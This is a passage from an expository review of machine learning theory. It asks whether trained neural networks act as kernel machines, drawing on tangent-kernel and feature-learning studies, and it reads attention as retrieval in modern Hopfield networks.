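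An experiment by Courtois and colleagues shows how much a kernel machine's success can depend on its kernel. They trained a small network on the same circle-and-disk task as Guo and colleagues. A support vector machine, a standard kernel machine for classification, failed at this task when it received the raw coordinates and drew a straight boundary between the classes. When it received the trained network's gradients instead, it classified every point correctly. This success was guaranteed because training had already made the classes linearly separable in the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the gradients include those outputs.

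For extremely wide networks, the kernel is known before training. Chen and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network trained with their hinge loss and weight penalty learns the same function as a support vector machine that uses the network's initial tangent kernel, if both start with the same outputs. For a network of finite width m, the bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to ln m/√m. In a test on 128 images of handwritten zeros and ones, a network 10,000 units wide closely followed the support vector machine throughout training, and wider networks followed it more closely. The name "kernel machine" is literally correct in the infinite-width limit, but practical networks have finite width, and their tangent kernels can change a great deal during training.

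### Filling in shapes and counting ones

Domingos's formula might still show that networks can only interpolate between their training examples, whether or not they should be called kernel machines. Courtois and colleagues investigated this using tasks that have an exact solution, asking whether gradient descent finds that solution when the network's structure allows it.

Their main task was to fill in a shape from its outline, a problem from 1970s debates about what early neural networks could do. A simple rule solves it: moving from left to right along each row of the image, you are inside the shape whenever you have crossed the outline an odd number of times.

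Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales, to fill in shapes, using 10,000 randomly generated examples. On 1,000 test shapes, its overlap with the correct answers was 99.80%, where overlap is the area that both filled shapes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The network filled in several tricky shapes perfectly, including one that the researchers thought might confuse a person, but on a still more complicated shape the overlap fell to 51%.

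Courtois and colleagues correctly reasoned that a network that had learned the exact rule would have managed the harder shape too. But the U-Net's failure does not show that it was comparing the outline with remembered ones. A network that had learned a procedure that was approximate or worked only over short distances could have failed in the same way. The U-Net's tangent kernel might have helped decide between these explanations, but computing it was infeasible for a network of that size.

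Courtois and colleagues then reduced the task to one dimension. The input was a string of 128 zeros and ones, and at each position the network had to output the parity of the string so far, meaning whether the number of ones was odd or even. Two ReLU units can compute the parity of two digits u and v, because max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u) equals 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. The team built a network that combines digits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so that with suitable weights it computes parity exactly. A width of two is enough in principle. They trained this network and several variants on 10,000 strings.

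| Network | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Matching structure, width below 8 | Missed the exact rule, unless it started very close to the correct weights |
| Matching structure, width 8 or more | Learned the exact rule; after training on strings with 10 ones, its error on strings with 20 ones was 10⁻⁷ |
| Slightly altered, for instance with one larger filter | Missed the exact rule at every width |
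| Many extra layers of filters | After training on strings with 10 ones, its error was about 10⁻⁴ on strings with 4 ones, 10⁻³ with 10 and 10⁻² with 20 |

A string with 20 ones differs in at least ten places from every training string with 10, so the successful network was not relying on close matches in the ordinary sense. The network with extra layers did not learn the exact rule, but simple similarity does not explain its errors either. It made about a tenth as many errors on strings with 4 ones as on strings with 10, the kind it had trained on. Its accuracy depended more on how many ones it had to count than on how closely a string resembled the training set.

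In another experiment, Courtois and colleagues trained a small, smooth network with plain gradient descent on the full training set. This matches Domingos's setting except that the steps were finite. Each input was a string of 64 digits with exactly two ones, and the network had to decide whether the middle position lay between them. After training on 1,024 of the 2,016 possible strings, the network classified all 2,016 correctly.

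Comparing the raw strings with their nearest neighbors would not solve this task, since two strings at the same distance from a third can have different labels. The trained network's tangent kernel gave the highest similarity to pairs of strings with exactly one 1 in common. That is not enough to give the answer either. A string with 1s at positions 10 and 50 shares a 1 with a string that has them at 10 and 20, but only the first has the middle between its 1s. In a two-dimensional plot, however, the strings' gradients fell into almost exactly the groups the rule requires: both 1s to the left of the middle, both to the right, or one on each side.

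With more than two ones per string, networks trained the same way lost accuracy outside the training set. The successful and unsuccessful networks all fit Domingos's formula, as did the two ReLU networks that learned a line, so we cannot tell from the formula's form whether a network has found a general rule or only interpolates.

Courtois and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos. They acknowledge that the parity network learned the correct algorithm but emphasize how easily small changes to its structure prevented this. They conclude that networks learn only by similarity and that nothing guarantees they will extrapolate. Their experiments support the claim that extrapolation isn't guaranteed. But the claim that networks learn only by similarity conflicts with their own successful cases, unless "similarity" is broad enough to include a comparison that computes parity exactly.

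They also say that the U-Net's failure appears to confirm Domingos's interpretation, although they trained it with Ranger, a more complex method that their theorem did not cover. In the experiment with more than two ones, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam solved the problem, but they could not extend the theorem to Adam. Guo and colleagues later proved a theorem for Adam, but it does not cover Ranger.

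## The case that networks learn features a fixed kernel lacks

An ordinary kernel machine compares inputs using a measure its designer chose before training. A neural network does the same only if its tangent kernel stays constant during training. Domingos's formula holds whether or not the kernel changes, so it leaves open whether networks learn new ways of comparing inputs. Theorists have worked out when the kernel stays constant, and several teams have compared networks trained under those conditions with ordinary networks, which do much better on images.

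### Why very wide networks keep their kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the tangent kernel of a fully connected network with infinitely wide hidden layers stays constant over any fixed length of training. Before training, the kernel is random because the weights are, but the randomness averages out as the number of units grows. In the limit, the kernel depends only on the number of layers, the nonlinear operation in each unit and the variance of the initial weights.

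The earlier network uvx shows why width has this effect. Place m copies of it side by side, each with its own two weights, and divide the sum of their outputs by √m:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ) x / √m.

The tangent kernel is now s·xx′, where s is the average of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over the copies. If the initial weights have variance 1, the expected value of s is 2. Suppose s starts at 2, the products uⱼvⱼ cancel so that the output starts at 0, and the network trains on the single example (1, 1). Gradient flow keeps s² − 4p²/m constant, where p is the output at x = 1, so s has risen to √(4 + 4/m) when p reaches 1.

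| Copies (m) | s before training | s after training | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| 100 | 2 | 2.01 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0001 | 0.005% |

In a wide network, each weight has to move only slightly, because many small changes add up to the required change in the output. Jacot and colleagues describe the same effect in deep networks, where each hidden unit changes less as the width grows, but the units' combined change is still large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning.

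If the kernel stays constant during training, Domingos's coefficients are the same for every query, which removes the main objection to calling the network a kernel machine.

Training also becomes predictable. For squared error, Jacot and colleagues showed that the error splits into separate patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the kernel. Because the kernel is constant, the rates don't change, so a pattern that is slow to learn at the start remains slow to learn throughout training.

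### The lazy regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that a network need not be wide to behave this way. They call training lazy when the loss falls substantially while the gradients of the output hardly change. Almost any differentiable model with an initial output of zero trains lazily if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor α. Its predictions then differ from those of a model with frozen gradients by an amount proportional to 1/α. For squared error, training is lazy if the following number is much smaller than 1:

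κ = (distance of the initial outputs from the targets) × (rate at which the gradients change as the weights move) / (size of the gradients)².

A network with two inputs illustrates both regimes. Let f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), with two training examples: input (1, 0) with target 1, and input (0, 1) with target 0. Only the first coordinate matters for the answer. The tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = (u·x)(u·x′) + v²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′).

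If u₁ and u₂ start at 0, then κ = 1/v². Gradient flow leaves u₂ at 0 and keeps v² − u₁² constant, so the final kernel can be calculated exactly.

| Starting v | κ | Kernel before training | Kernel after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.01x₁x₁′ + 0.01x₂x₂′ | 2.00x₁x₁′ + 1.005x₂x₂′ |
| 10 | 0.01 | 100x₁x₁′ + 100x₂x₂′ | 100.02x₁x₁′ + 100.01x₂x₂′ |

The network learns features when v starts at 0.1. Both v and u₁ have to grow to about 1, and the kernel ends up giving the first coordinate twice as much weight as the second. When v starts at 10, u₁ only has to reach 0.1, and the kernel stays within 0.02% of its starting values.

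Both networks end up computing f(x) = x₁, but they would respond differently to more data. Suppose we freeze both kernels and add the example (1, 1) with target 2, which requires the output there to rise by 1. The first network's kernel assigns two thirds of the rise to x₁ and one third to x₂, because it reflects the earlier evidence about which coordinate matters. The second network's kernel, which doesn't reflect that evidence, divides the rise almost equally.

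Chizat and colleagues tested lazy training on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They used widened versions of two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, and made training lazy by setting α to ten million. VGG-11 classified 89.7% of test images correctly after ordinary training and 61.7% after lazy training. For ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%.

These gaps overstate the value of learned features. The lazy networks failed to fit even their training images, reaching only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on them. The researchers attribute this to directions in which the frozen model learns extremely slowly. Two other methods with features fixed in advance reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the test images, much closer to the ordinary networks' accuracy.

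### A task that no fixed kernel can learn

A network that outperforms its own initial kernel might still be matched by a better fixed kernel. Malach, Kamath and colleagues proved in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) that gradient descent can learn some tasks on which every fixed kernel of reasonable size does little better than guessing.

In the task, each input is a list of n digits, each 1 or −1. The label is the parity of k of these digits, expressed as their product, and the learner is not told which k. Most inputs are completely random, but in a small fraction α of them the digits are more often 1 than −1, with an average of 1/2.

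This lean gives a weak signal of which digits are relevant. Multiplying the label by one of the k relevant digits cancels that digit and leaves a product of k − 1 digits, which averages 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ over the leaning inputs. Multiplying the label by an irrelevant digit gives a product of k + 1 digits, which averages 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. Each relevant digit is therefore four times as strongly correlated with the label as an irrelevant one.

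Malach and colleagues' network starts as a linear predictor with every weight at zero. With exact gradients, a single training step raises the weights of the relevant digits to 4/n and the other weights to 1/n. A fixed module multiplies the digits whose weights are at least 3/n, so the network makes no errors after one step.

A fixed kernel is chosen before anyone knows which digits matter. If k is about log₂ n, the number of possible sets of k digits grows faster than any power of n. On random inputs, the products for different sets are uncorrelated, so a kernel with a moderate number of features cannot match them all. Malach and colleagues proved that for any such kernel, the loss stays close to 0.5 for some set of digits, which is the loss of a model that always outputs 0.

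There are about 95 billion ways to choose seven relevant digits from 128. In a test of this size, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units learned the parity of the relevant digits when some inputs were biased toward 1. The theorem implies that no kernel with as many features as this network has parameters can do much better than chance.

The specially built network already contained the multiplication module, so training only had to find the relevant digits. Finding them is the whole difficulty of the task, and a fixed kernel cannot do it, even if one describes the process as selecting from predefined features, as Domingos does.

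The same paper proves that if a network's output starts at zero everywhere and gradient descent then learns the task, the initial tangent kernel must do at least slightly better than guessing. In such cases, training amplifies a weak advantage the initial kernel already had. If the output does not start at zero everywhere, gradient descent can succeed even on tasks where no reasonably sized kernel has a useful advantage over guessing.

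Malach and colleagues also point out that the tangent kernel at a trained network's final weights always matches the network. But nobody could choose that kernel, or Domingos's path kernel, in advance without already knowing which digits matter.

### How much the kernel changes in practice

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how the tangent kernel of ResNet20, a convolutional network, changes during training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They trained the network normally up to some point, then froze its gradients and continued training with the kernel fixed as it was at that point. Ordinary training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set.

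Freezing the gradients after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error that resulted from freezing them at the start. Freezing them after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as ordinary training. The kernel changed fastest in the first few epochs and then more slowly at a steady rate, even with a constant learning rate. Training after the freeze started from the outputs the network had already learned, so the low error is not due to the kernel alone.

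Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by using only the gradients, not the outputs, as features. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish dogs from horses in computer-generated images that resemble CIFAR-10, and measured how its error fell as the number of training images, n, increased. The error was roughly proportional to 1/nᵝ, so a larger β means extra data helps more. The last column of the table follows from β.

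| Model | β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| The network's own tangent kernel before training | 0.185 | 42 times |

Because the exponents differ, the network's advantage grows with the amount of data. The network's exponent stayed between 0.26 and 0.33 when the researchers changed its width, learning rate and other training settings. With the amount of data fixed, widening the network first lowered its error, but at extreme widths the error rose toward that of the infinite-width kernel, as the theorem of Jacot and colleagues predicts.

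Vyas and colleagues also took the tangent kernel from the fully trained network and fitted a kernel machine with it to the same training images. This machine was almost as accurate as the network, so the better kernel that training produced can explain the network's advantage over its initial kernel in this experiment. The kernel also improved when the network trained on more images, up to about a million, even though the researchers fitted the kernel machine to only 500 images in each test.

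Vyas and colleagues disagree with Fort and colleagues about the timing of these changes. On logarithmic scales for both time and error, the kernel's performance hardly changed for about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch. It then improved steadily, with no slower phase, until the error on the training images fell below 5%. Vyas and colleagues consider the two sets of measurements compatible, because steady improvement on logarithmic scales looks like an early burst on ordinary ones.

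These measurements are several years old and involve small image classifiers. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Guo and colleagues also found that the tangent kernel came to group images by class during training. None of these studies tracked a language model's kernel through its initial training.

### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task, often with few examples. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) found in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning is sometimes close to lazy training. They studied masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words, on 14 language tasks.

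Two methods are common for fine-tuning a pretrained language model to judge whether a review is positive. One adds a new output layer. The other adds a prompt such as "This is" and a blank after the review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". Malladi and colleagues built a fixed kernel from the model's gradients before fine-tuning. The kernel performed well only with a suitable prompt. When it did, fine-tuning often resembled kernel training, with nearly constant gradients and outputs that changed almost linearly with the weights.

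They attribute this to the prompt, which turns the new task into one the model has already practiced. Their theory assumes that wider models fill in the blank better and that an infinitely wide one would already solve the task. The outputs then start close to their targets, which makes κ small, so the weights barely have to move. They also derive a different kernel for Adam, the usual training method for such models. This kernel uses only the signs of the training example's gradients and applies only early in training.

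The lookup description fits lazy fine-tuning fairly well. The model's new output is its old output plus a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the fine-tuning examples, and the measure of similarity hardly changes during fine-tuning. But that measure comes from the model's earlier training on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning can be lazy because the model has already learned useful features, so lazy fine-tuning is no evidence that the original training was lazy.

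### Kernel machines that learn features

Feature learning does not require a neural network. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the recursive feature machine, a kernel machine that learns its own measure of similarity. Its kernel is

K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖_M), where ‖x − z‖_M² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

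The matrix M determines how much each direction of the input counts toward the distance, and γ how quickly similarity falls with distance. At first, M gives every direction equal weight. The method then alternates between two steps:

1. Fit an ordinary kernel machine to the training examples with the current M.
2. At each training example, calculate how the prediction f changes with each input coordinate, which gives a gradient ∇f. Replace M with the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples.

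These gradients are taken with respect to the inputs, while the tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights. If the first fit is close to f(x) = x₁, each gradient is close to (1, 0), so the new M almost ignores the second coordinate. The distance between (1, 0) and (1, 5) was five units, but measured with the new M it is close to zero.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that fully connected networks learn features in much the same way. On four face-classification tasks, the pattern of first-layer weights in trained networks correlated at 0.97 or higher with the averaged gradients. Their proofs cover only restricted cases, such as training one layer at a time. A network may also learn features other than the intended ones. One network trained to detect lipstick was 91% accurate. Its accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points when the researchers gave every face the same lips,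 but by 27 points when they replaced the eyes.

On 121 datasets of ordinary tables, the recursive feature machine had the highest average accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.4% |
| The same type of kernel without feature learning | 83.8% |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 82.7% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

Both fixed kernels beat the neural networks here, and feature learning added less than two points, so the benefit of learned features depends heavily on the task. The machine also learns only features of the raw input, comparable to those of a network's first layer. It does not build further features from them, as a deep network's later layers can.

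Feature learning makes a much larger difference in modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 61, for example, 60 + 3 gives 2. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained recursive feature machines on part of the table of these sums and tested them on the rest. Each input has 122 positions, 61 for each of the two numbers, and every position is 0 except for the two that mark the numbers, which are 1.

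This encoding makes the initial comparison useless. Two inputs overlap only if they have the same first or second number, but two different pairs with the same sum must differ in both. For example, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer but no overlap, while 3 + 5 and 3 + 6 overlap but have different answers.

In the first eight rounds, the machine fit all its training examples exactly but got almost none of the test sums right. Its test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Throughout those eight rounds, M had been developing a striped pattern, in which the entry linking two numbers depends only on their difference or only on their sum, with 61 treated as 0. When Mallinar and colleagues gave ordinary kernel machines random features with this pattern, the machines learned the arithmetic easily. Neural networks trained on the same kind of task developed similar patterns, and theoretical evidence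 suggests that the networks and kernel machines use the same algorithm.

### What representation learning means if the kernel is learned

In kernel terms, representation learning means that the training data changes which inputs count as similar. By this definition, a lazy network does not learn representations, but ResNet20 and the recursive feature machine do.

Training would support Domingos's claim that networks do little representation learning only if it left the kernel close to where it started, and in the image classifiers it did not. He could still call the change a selection from what the architecture makes available, but that description would also fit the discovery of an entirely new concept, since the architecture must allow weights that represent it.

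The recursive feature machine also shows that a model can learn a representation and still use stored examples. After training, it is a standard kernel machine and needs its training examples to answer any query. In the modular arithmetic test, it failed in the first round and got every answer right in the last, with the same training examples throughout. Each round also recalculated the coefficients, but by the same procedure, so the improvement came from the change in M.

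## Attention as memory retrieval, and what it retrieves

Kernel formulas describe a whole trained network as a comparison with its training examples. Other results describe one component, attention, as retrieval from an associative memory. An associative memory returns a stored pattern when given a partial or noisy version of it. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

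### Hopfield's network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a memory made of N neurons, each with the value 1 or −1. A pattern is a list of N such values. The weight between two neurons is the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values. To retrieve a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and updates one neuron at a time. Each neuron's new value is the sign of the weighted sum of the other neurons' values.

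Suppose the network stores the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) and starts from (1, 1, −1, 1), where the last value is wrong. The fourth neuron's weights to the others are −1, −1 and 1, so the weighted sum of their values is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 and it switches to −1. The other three neurons keep their values, so the network has recovered the stored pattern.

Hopfield's energy function explains why this works. If σ is the current state and ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on are the stored patterns, the energy is

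E = −½ Σᵢ (ξᵢ · σ)².

The dot product ξᵢ · σ is the overlap, the number of neurons that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree. Updates lower the energy until the state reaches a local minimum, which is usually a stored pattern. In the example, the overlap rises from 2 to 4 and the energy falls from −2 to −8.

*Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) gives the known limit on how many random patterns the network can store as about 0.14N, where N is the number of neurons. A network of 100 neurons can therefore store about 14. With more patterns, neighboring low points merge into states that match none of them.

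### Sharper energies and larger memories

Krotov and Hopfield traced the problem to the square in the energy function. The energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a pattern, so the contributions of the other patterns can outweigh that pattern's own. They replaced the square with a higher power n, which makes the closest pattern count for much more, and found that the capacity for N neurons grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹. For 100 neurons, at the error rate that allows 14 patterns when n = 2, their formula gives about 470 patterns when n = 3 and about 9,300 when n = 4.

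They also gave an example in which retrieval and calculation are the same thing. A network of three neurons, x, y and z, stores the four rows of a truth table in which z is 1 if x and y differ and −1 if they match. To use the table, one fixes x and y and gives z the value with the lower energy. With n = 2, every state has the same energy, so the method fails. With n = 3, the four rows' contributions to the energy add up to 24xyz, which is lowest when z = −xy, so consulting every row of the table amounts to multiplying x and y and changing the sign.

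Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential. They proved that the network can then store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with N, and that updating each neuron once repairs a damaged pattern with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. Storing more patterns reduces the damage the network can repair. The table illustrates the limits their formula implies for N = 100, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them because it concerns very large N.

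| Wrong neurons in the starting state | Limit on the number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 of 100 | 98 million |
| 25 of 100 | 690 |

These capacities assume that every value in every pattern was chosen by an independent coin toss. Patterns that resemble each other are harder to tell apart. The limit also depends on what counts as success. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) distinguishes the load at which a randomly chosen pattern is almost certainly retrievable from the load at which all of them are.

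The exponential-capacity version of Hopfield's network has to keep every pattern separately, because its update rule compares the state with each one, so the storage it needs grows with the number of patterns. Hopfield's original network blends all the patterns into one table of N × N weights, much like the superposition that Domingos attributes to trained networks. In this respect the modern network is closer to a lookup table than the original was.

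### The update rule that matches attention

Neural networks trained by gradient descent need quantities that change smoothly, so Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, let the states and patterns be lists of any real numbers. Let ξ now be the state, let x₁ to x_N be the stored patterns, and let X be the matrix with these patterns as its columns. Apart from a constant, their energy is

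E = −(1/β) ln Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ · ξ) + ½ ξ · ξ.

The first term is low when the state strongly resembles at least one pattern, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The number β sets how sharply the network prefers the best match. Ramsauer and colleagues derived an update that lowers this energy:

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ state).

Multiplying Xᵀ by the state gives the dot product of the state with each pattern. Softmax turns these similarities, multiplied by β, into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying X by these weights gives the weighted average of the patterns.

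For example, let the patterns be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the state be (1.0, 0.8, 0.1). The similarities are then 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Because each pattern has a 1 in a different position and 0s elsewhere, the new state is the list of weights.

| β | State after one update | After two | After many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.28 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

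At β = 10, the first update nearly retrieves the first pattern, and the second retrieves it almost exactly. At β = 1, the first update gives a blend, and further updates move the state toward the plain average of all three patterns, whatever the starting state. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that both outcomes occur in general. They also proved that if a few patterns resemble each other and differ from the rest, there can be a resting point near their average, which they call a metastable state.

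Their retrieval theorems depend on a pattern's separation, which is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. If the starting state is close enough to the pattern, the error after one update has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially as β times the separation grows. In the example, the separation is 1 and the theorem requires a starting state within 0.5 of the pattern. The starting state is 0.81 away from the first pattern, so the theorem does not cover it, although one update at β = 10 reduces the distance to 0.17.

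Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the network can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension d, the number of entries in each pattern. A pattern counts as stored if there is a resting point near it, which need not be exactly on it. The guaranteed number depends heavily on β and on the length of the patterns as vectors. In one of their examples, with d = 20 and β = 1, it is only 7. With the other settings unchanged, it is about 1.7 million at d = 64, for patterns of length 24. For patterns of length 8 and β = 1/8, the value that attention uses at d = 64, the formula guarantees nothing. A trained network can compensate by producing longer vectors, which has the same effect as raising β.

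### Queries, keys and values

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this list by three learned matrices to produce three new lists, called the query, key and value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to, divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the query, and applies softmax to get a set of weights. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the values.

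| Modern Hopfield network | Attention |
|---|---|
| State | Query |
| Stored patterns | Keys |
| β | 1/√d |
| Weights, softmax(β Xᵀ state) | Attention weights |
| New state, an average of the patterns | Average of the keys, which a further matrix turns into values |

Attention also has the form of kernel regression, with exp(β × query · key) in place of the Gaussian kernel. If the values attached to the three patterns are 10, 20 and 40, the output is 19.2 at β = 1 and 11.2 at β = 10. However, this similarity is not strictly a kernel. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so the score of token A's query against token B's key can differ from the score of B's query against A's key.

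In ordinary self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the tokens in the prompt and the text generated so far. The stored patterns in the theorem are therefore the keys of these tokens, and they last only until the conversation ends. Suppose an idealized attention layer is given the text "Anna lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Anna's city is". The query at the last word matches the key at "Oslo", and the layer passes on the value stored there. If the user replaces "Oslo" with "Lima", the layer passes on "Lima" instead, even though the model's weights have not changed.

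So the capacity theorem concerns how many context tokens a layer can distinguish, not how many training examples the model has memorized. Training affects retrieval by setting the matrices that produce the queries and keys, which determine which tokens match. Learning also changed the measure of similarity in the recursive feature machine, but there the stored items were training examples.

However, only the first layer computes its keys directly from the prompt's words. Later layers use token lists that earlier layers have altered, which can add information from the weights. For example, a later key at "Oslo" may reflect the fact that Oslo is in Norway, which the prompt did not mention. The attention update does not explain how the weights came to store that fact or how the network retrieved it.

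### How many tokens each BERT head averages

Each attention layer contains several heads, which are separate attention operations with their own matrices. Ramsauer and colleagues examined the heads of BERT, a masked language model, to see whether they retrieve single tokens or blend many. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens whose attention weights add up to 90%. In the three-pattern example, this count is three at β = 1 and two at β = 10. They sorted the heads into four classes by their median count over many texts. The token counts below are for texts of 512 tokens.

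| Tokens that receive 90% of the weight | Where such heads are common |
|---|---|
| More than 256 | First layers |
| 65 to 256 | Middle layers, especially 3 to 5 |
| 17 to 64 | Last layers |
| 16 or fewer | Middle layers, especially 6 to 8 |

Most of the heads averaged over groups of tokens. Even the most selective class includes heads that spread their weight over as many as 16 tokens, so the theorem about retrieving one well-separated pattern describes an extreme case that many heads are not close to. Ramsauer and colleagues suggested that some heads in the first layers, which average over almost all tokens, could be replaced with a simpler operation. Its weights would depend only on a token's position, not its content, so it would not be retrieval.

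They also trained a small BERT from scratch and tracked its attention heads during training. Many heads in the middle layers became highly selective after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the loss dropped sharply. This suggests that selective attention helps the model, but the researchers noted that the change could be a side effect, and the timing alone can't rule that out. BERT is also far smaller than today's language models, in which a different share of heads may be selective.

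### Layers that do store training data

The Hopfield update works with any set of patterns, and Ramsauer and colleagues designed layers that fill the memory from other sources.

| Type of layer | Stored patterns | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Tokens in the current context | Tokens in the current context |
| Pooling layer | Parts of the current input | Learned in training, then fixed |
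| Layer with a reference set | Training examples | Current input |
| Layer with a learned memory | Learned parameters | Current input |

The lookup reading is literally true of an attention layer whose memory is the training set. If each stored item is a training input with its label, the layer performs a form of kernel regression and cannot run without the training set. Ramsauer and colleagues stored training data as patterns for four drug-design tasks, such as predicting side effects, and reported the best results at the time on two of them. Even in such a layer, trained matrices can determine which examples count as similar.

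Pooling layers reverse these roles. In one application, the stored patterns were about 300,000 immune receptor sequences from a single person, and the network had to judge that person's immune status. Training supplied only the query, a fixed pattern to search for among those sequences.

When the stored patterns are learned parameters, it is less clear what the memory contains. The patterns can start as copies of training examples and drift away from them during training, or they can start as random numbers. Krotov and Hopfield started with random numbers in a network for handwritten digits, which had 2,000 memories for 60,000 training images. With a low power n, the learned memories did not look like digits and acted as features that many images share. With a high power, they looked more like blurred, typical digits. Neither kind needs to be a copy of any training image. Some researchers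 describe the feed-forward layers of transformers, which process each token separately, as memories of this type, with the patterns stored in the weights.

### Where the match with attention ends

*Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions under which attention exactly matches retrieval in a Hopfield network: there is a single head, β equals 1/√d, and the query, key and value matrices leave their inputs unchanged. Real transformers meet only the condition on β.

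The value matrix is the largest difference between attention and a Hopfield network. A Hopfield network returns the pattern it has found, or a blend of patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues extended this by multiplying the retrieved blend of keys by a further matrix, but a transformer computes its values directly from the tokens with a separate matrix. *Modern Hopfield Networks Require Chain-of-Thought to Solve NC^1-Hard Problems* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that this gives the layer more freedom. The value a layer retrieves can be quite different from the key used to find it. The energy function accounts for the attention weights but not for the layer's output.

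An attention layer also performs one update, whereas a classical Hopfield network repeats its update until the state settles. Stacking attention layers does not repeat the same update, because each layer has its own matrices and the token vectors change between layers, so both the query and the stored patterns differ from one layer to the next.

Softmax never gives any pattern a weight of exactly zero, so even a good match comes back slightly mixed with the others. Santos and colleagues proved that replacing softmax with a function that can output zeros makes retrieval exact if the patterns are sufficiently separated. With one such function, sparsemax, the three-pattern example gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 at β = 1, and returns exactly the first pattern whenever β is at least 5. The standard transformer uses softmax, so it performs at best approximate retrieval.

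Cao and colleagues proved that a stack of Hopfield layers can compute no more than a certain kind of shallow circuit if the number of layers stays fixed as inputs get longer. If those circuits are weaker than slightly deeper ones, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, the network cannot solve some step-by-step problems, such as working out the final order of five objects after a long list of rearrangements. It can solve this problem if it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, a procedure called chain of thought. Earlier researchers had proved the same kind of limit for ordinary transformers, so the limit comes from the fixed number of layers and is not a special weakness of retrieval. Writing to the context also changes the memory, so the network can retrieve results it has just computed, which no one stored beforehand.

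### Tests in small transformers and image generators

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) provides the most direct test of what attention does with its stored patterns. Each prompt contained clean points from some distribution, such as the surface of a sphere, followed by one point with random noise added, and the network had to estimate that point's clean version. The distribution changed from prompt to prompt, so the network could not find the answer by remembering earlier prompts.

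For this task, a blend of patterns can be more accurate than retrieving one. Suppose the three patterns of the earlier example are the only possible clean points and are equally likely, and the noisy point is (1.0, 0.8, 0.1). If the noise has variance 1, the probabilities that each pattern was the original are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, the same as the attention weights at β = 1. Retrieving the first pattern gives an expected squared error of 1.10, while the blend with these weights gives 0.63, the lowest possible. If the noise variance is 0.1, the right setting is β = 10, and the best answer is close to retrieval. More generally, Smart and colleagues proved that for points on a sphere around the origin, one attention step with β equal to 1 divided by the noise variance approaches the best possible estimate as the number of clean points grows.

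They then trained one-layer transformers from random weights, with 500 clean points per prompt in 16 dimensions. In all three families of distributions they tried, the error came close to the theoretical minimum, and the learned matrices did little more than rescale their inputs, as the theory predicts. So a trained layer took one step down the energy function of a Hopfield network whose memories were the points in the prompt. More steps could make the estimate worse, because the state might drift to a resting point that no longer depends on the query, as in the example at β = 1.

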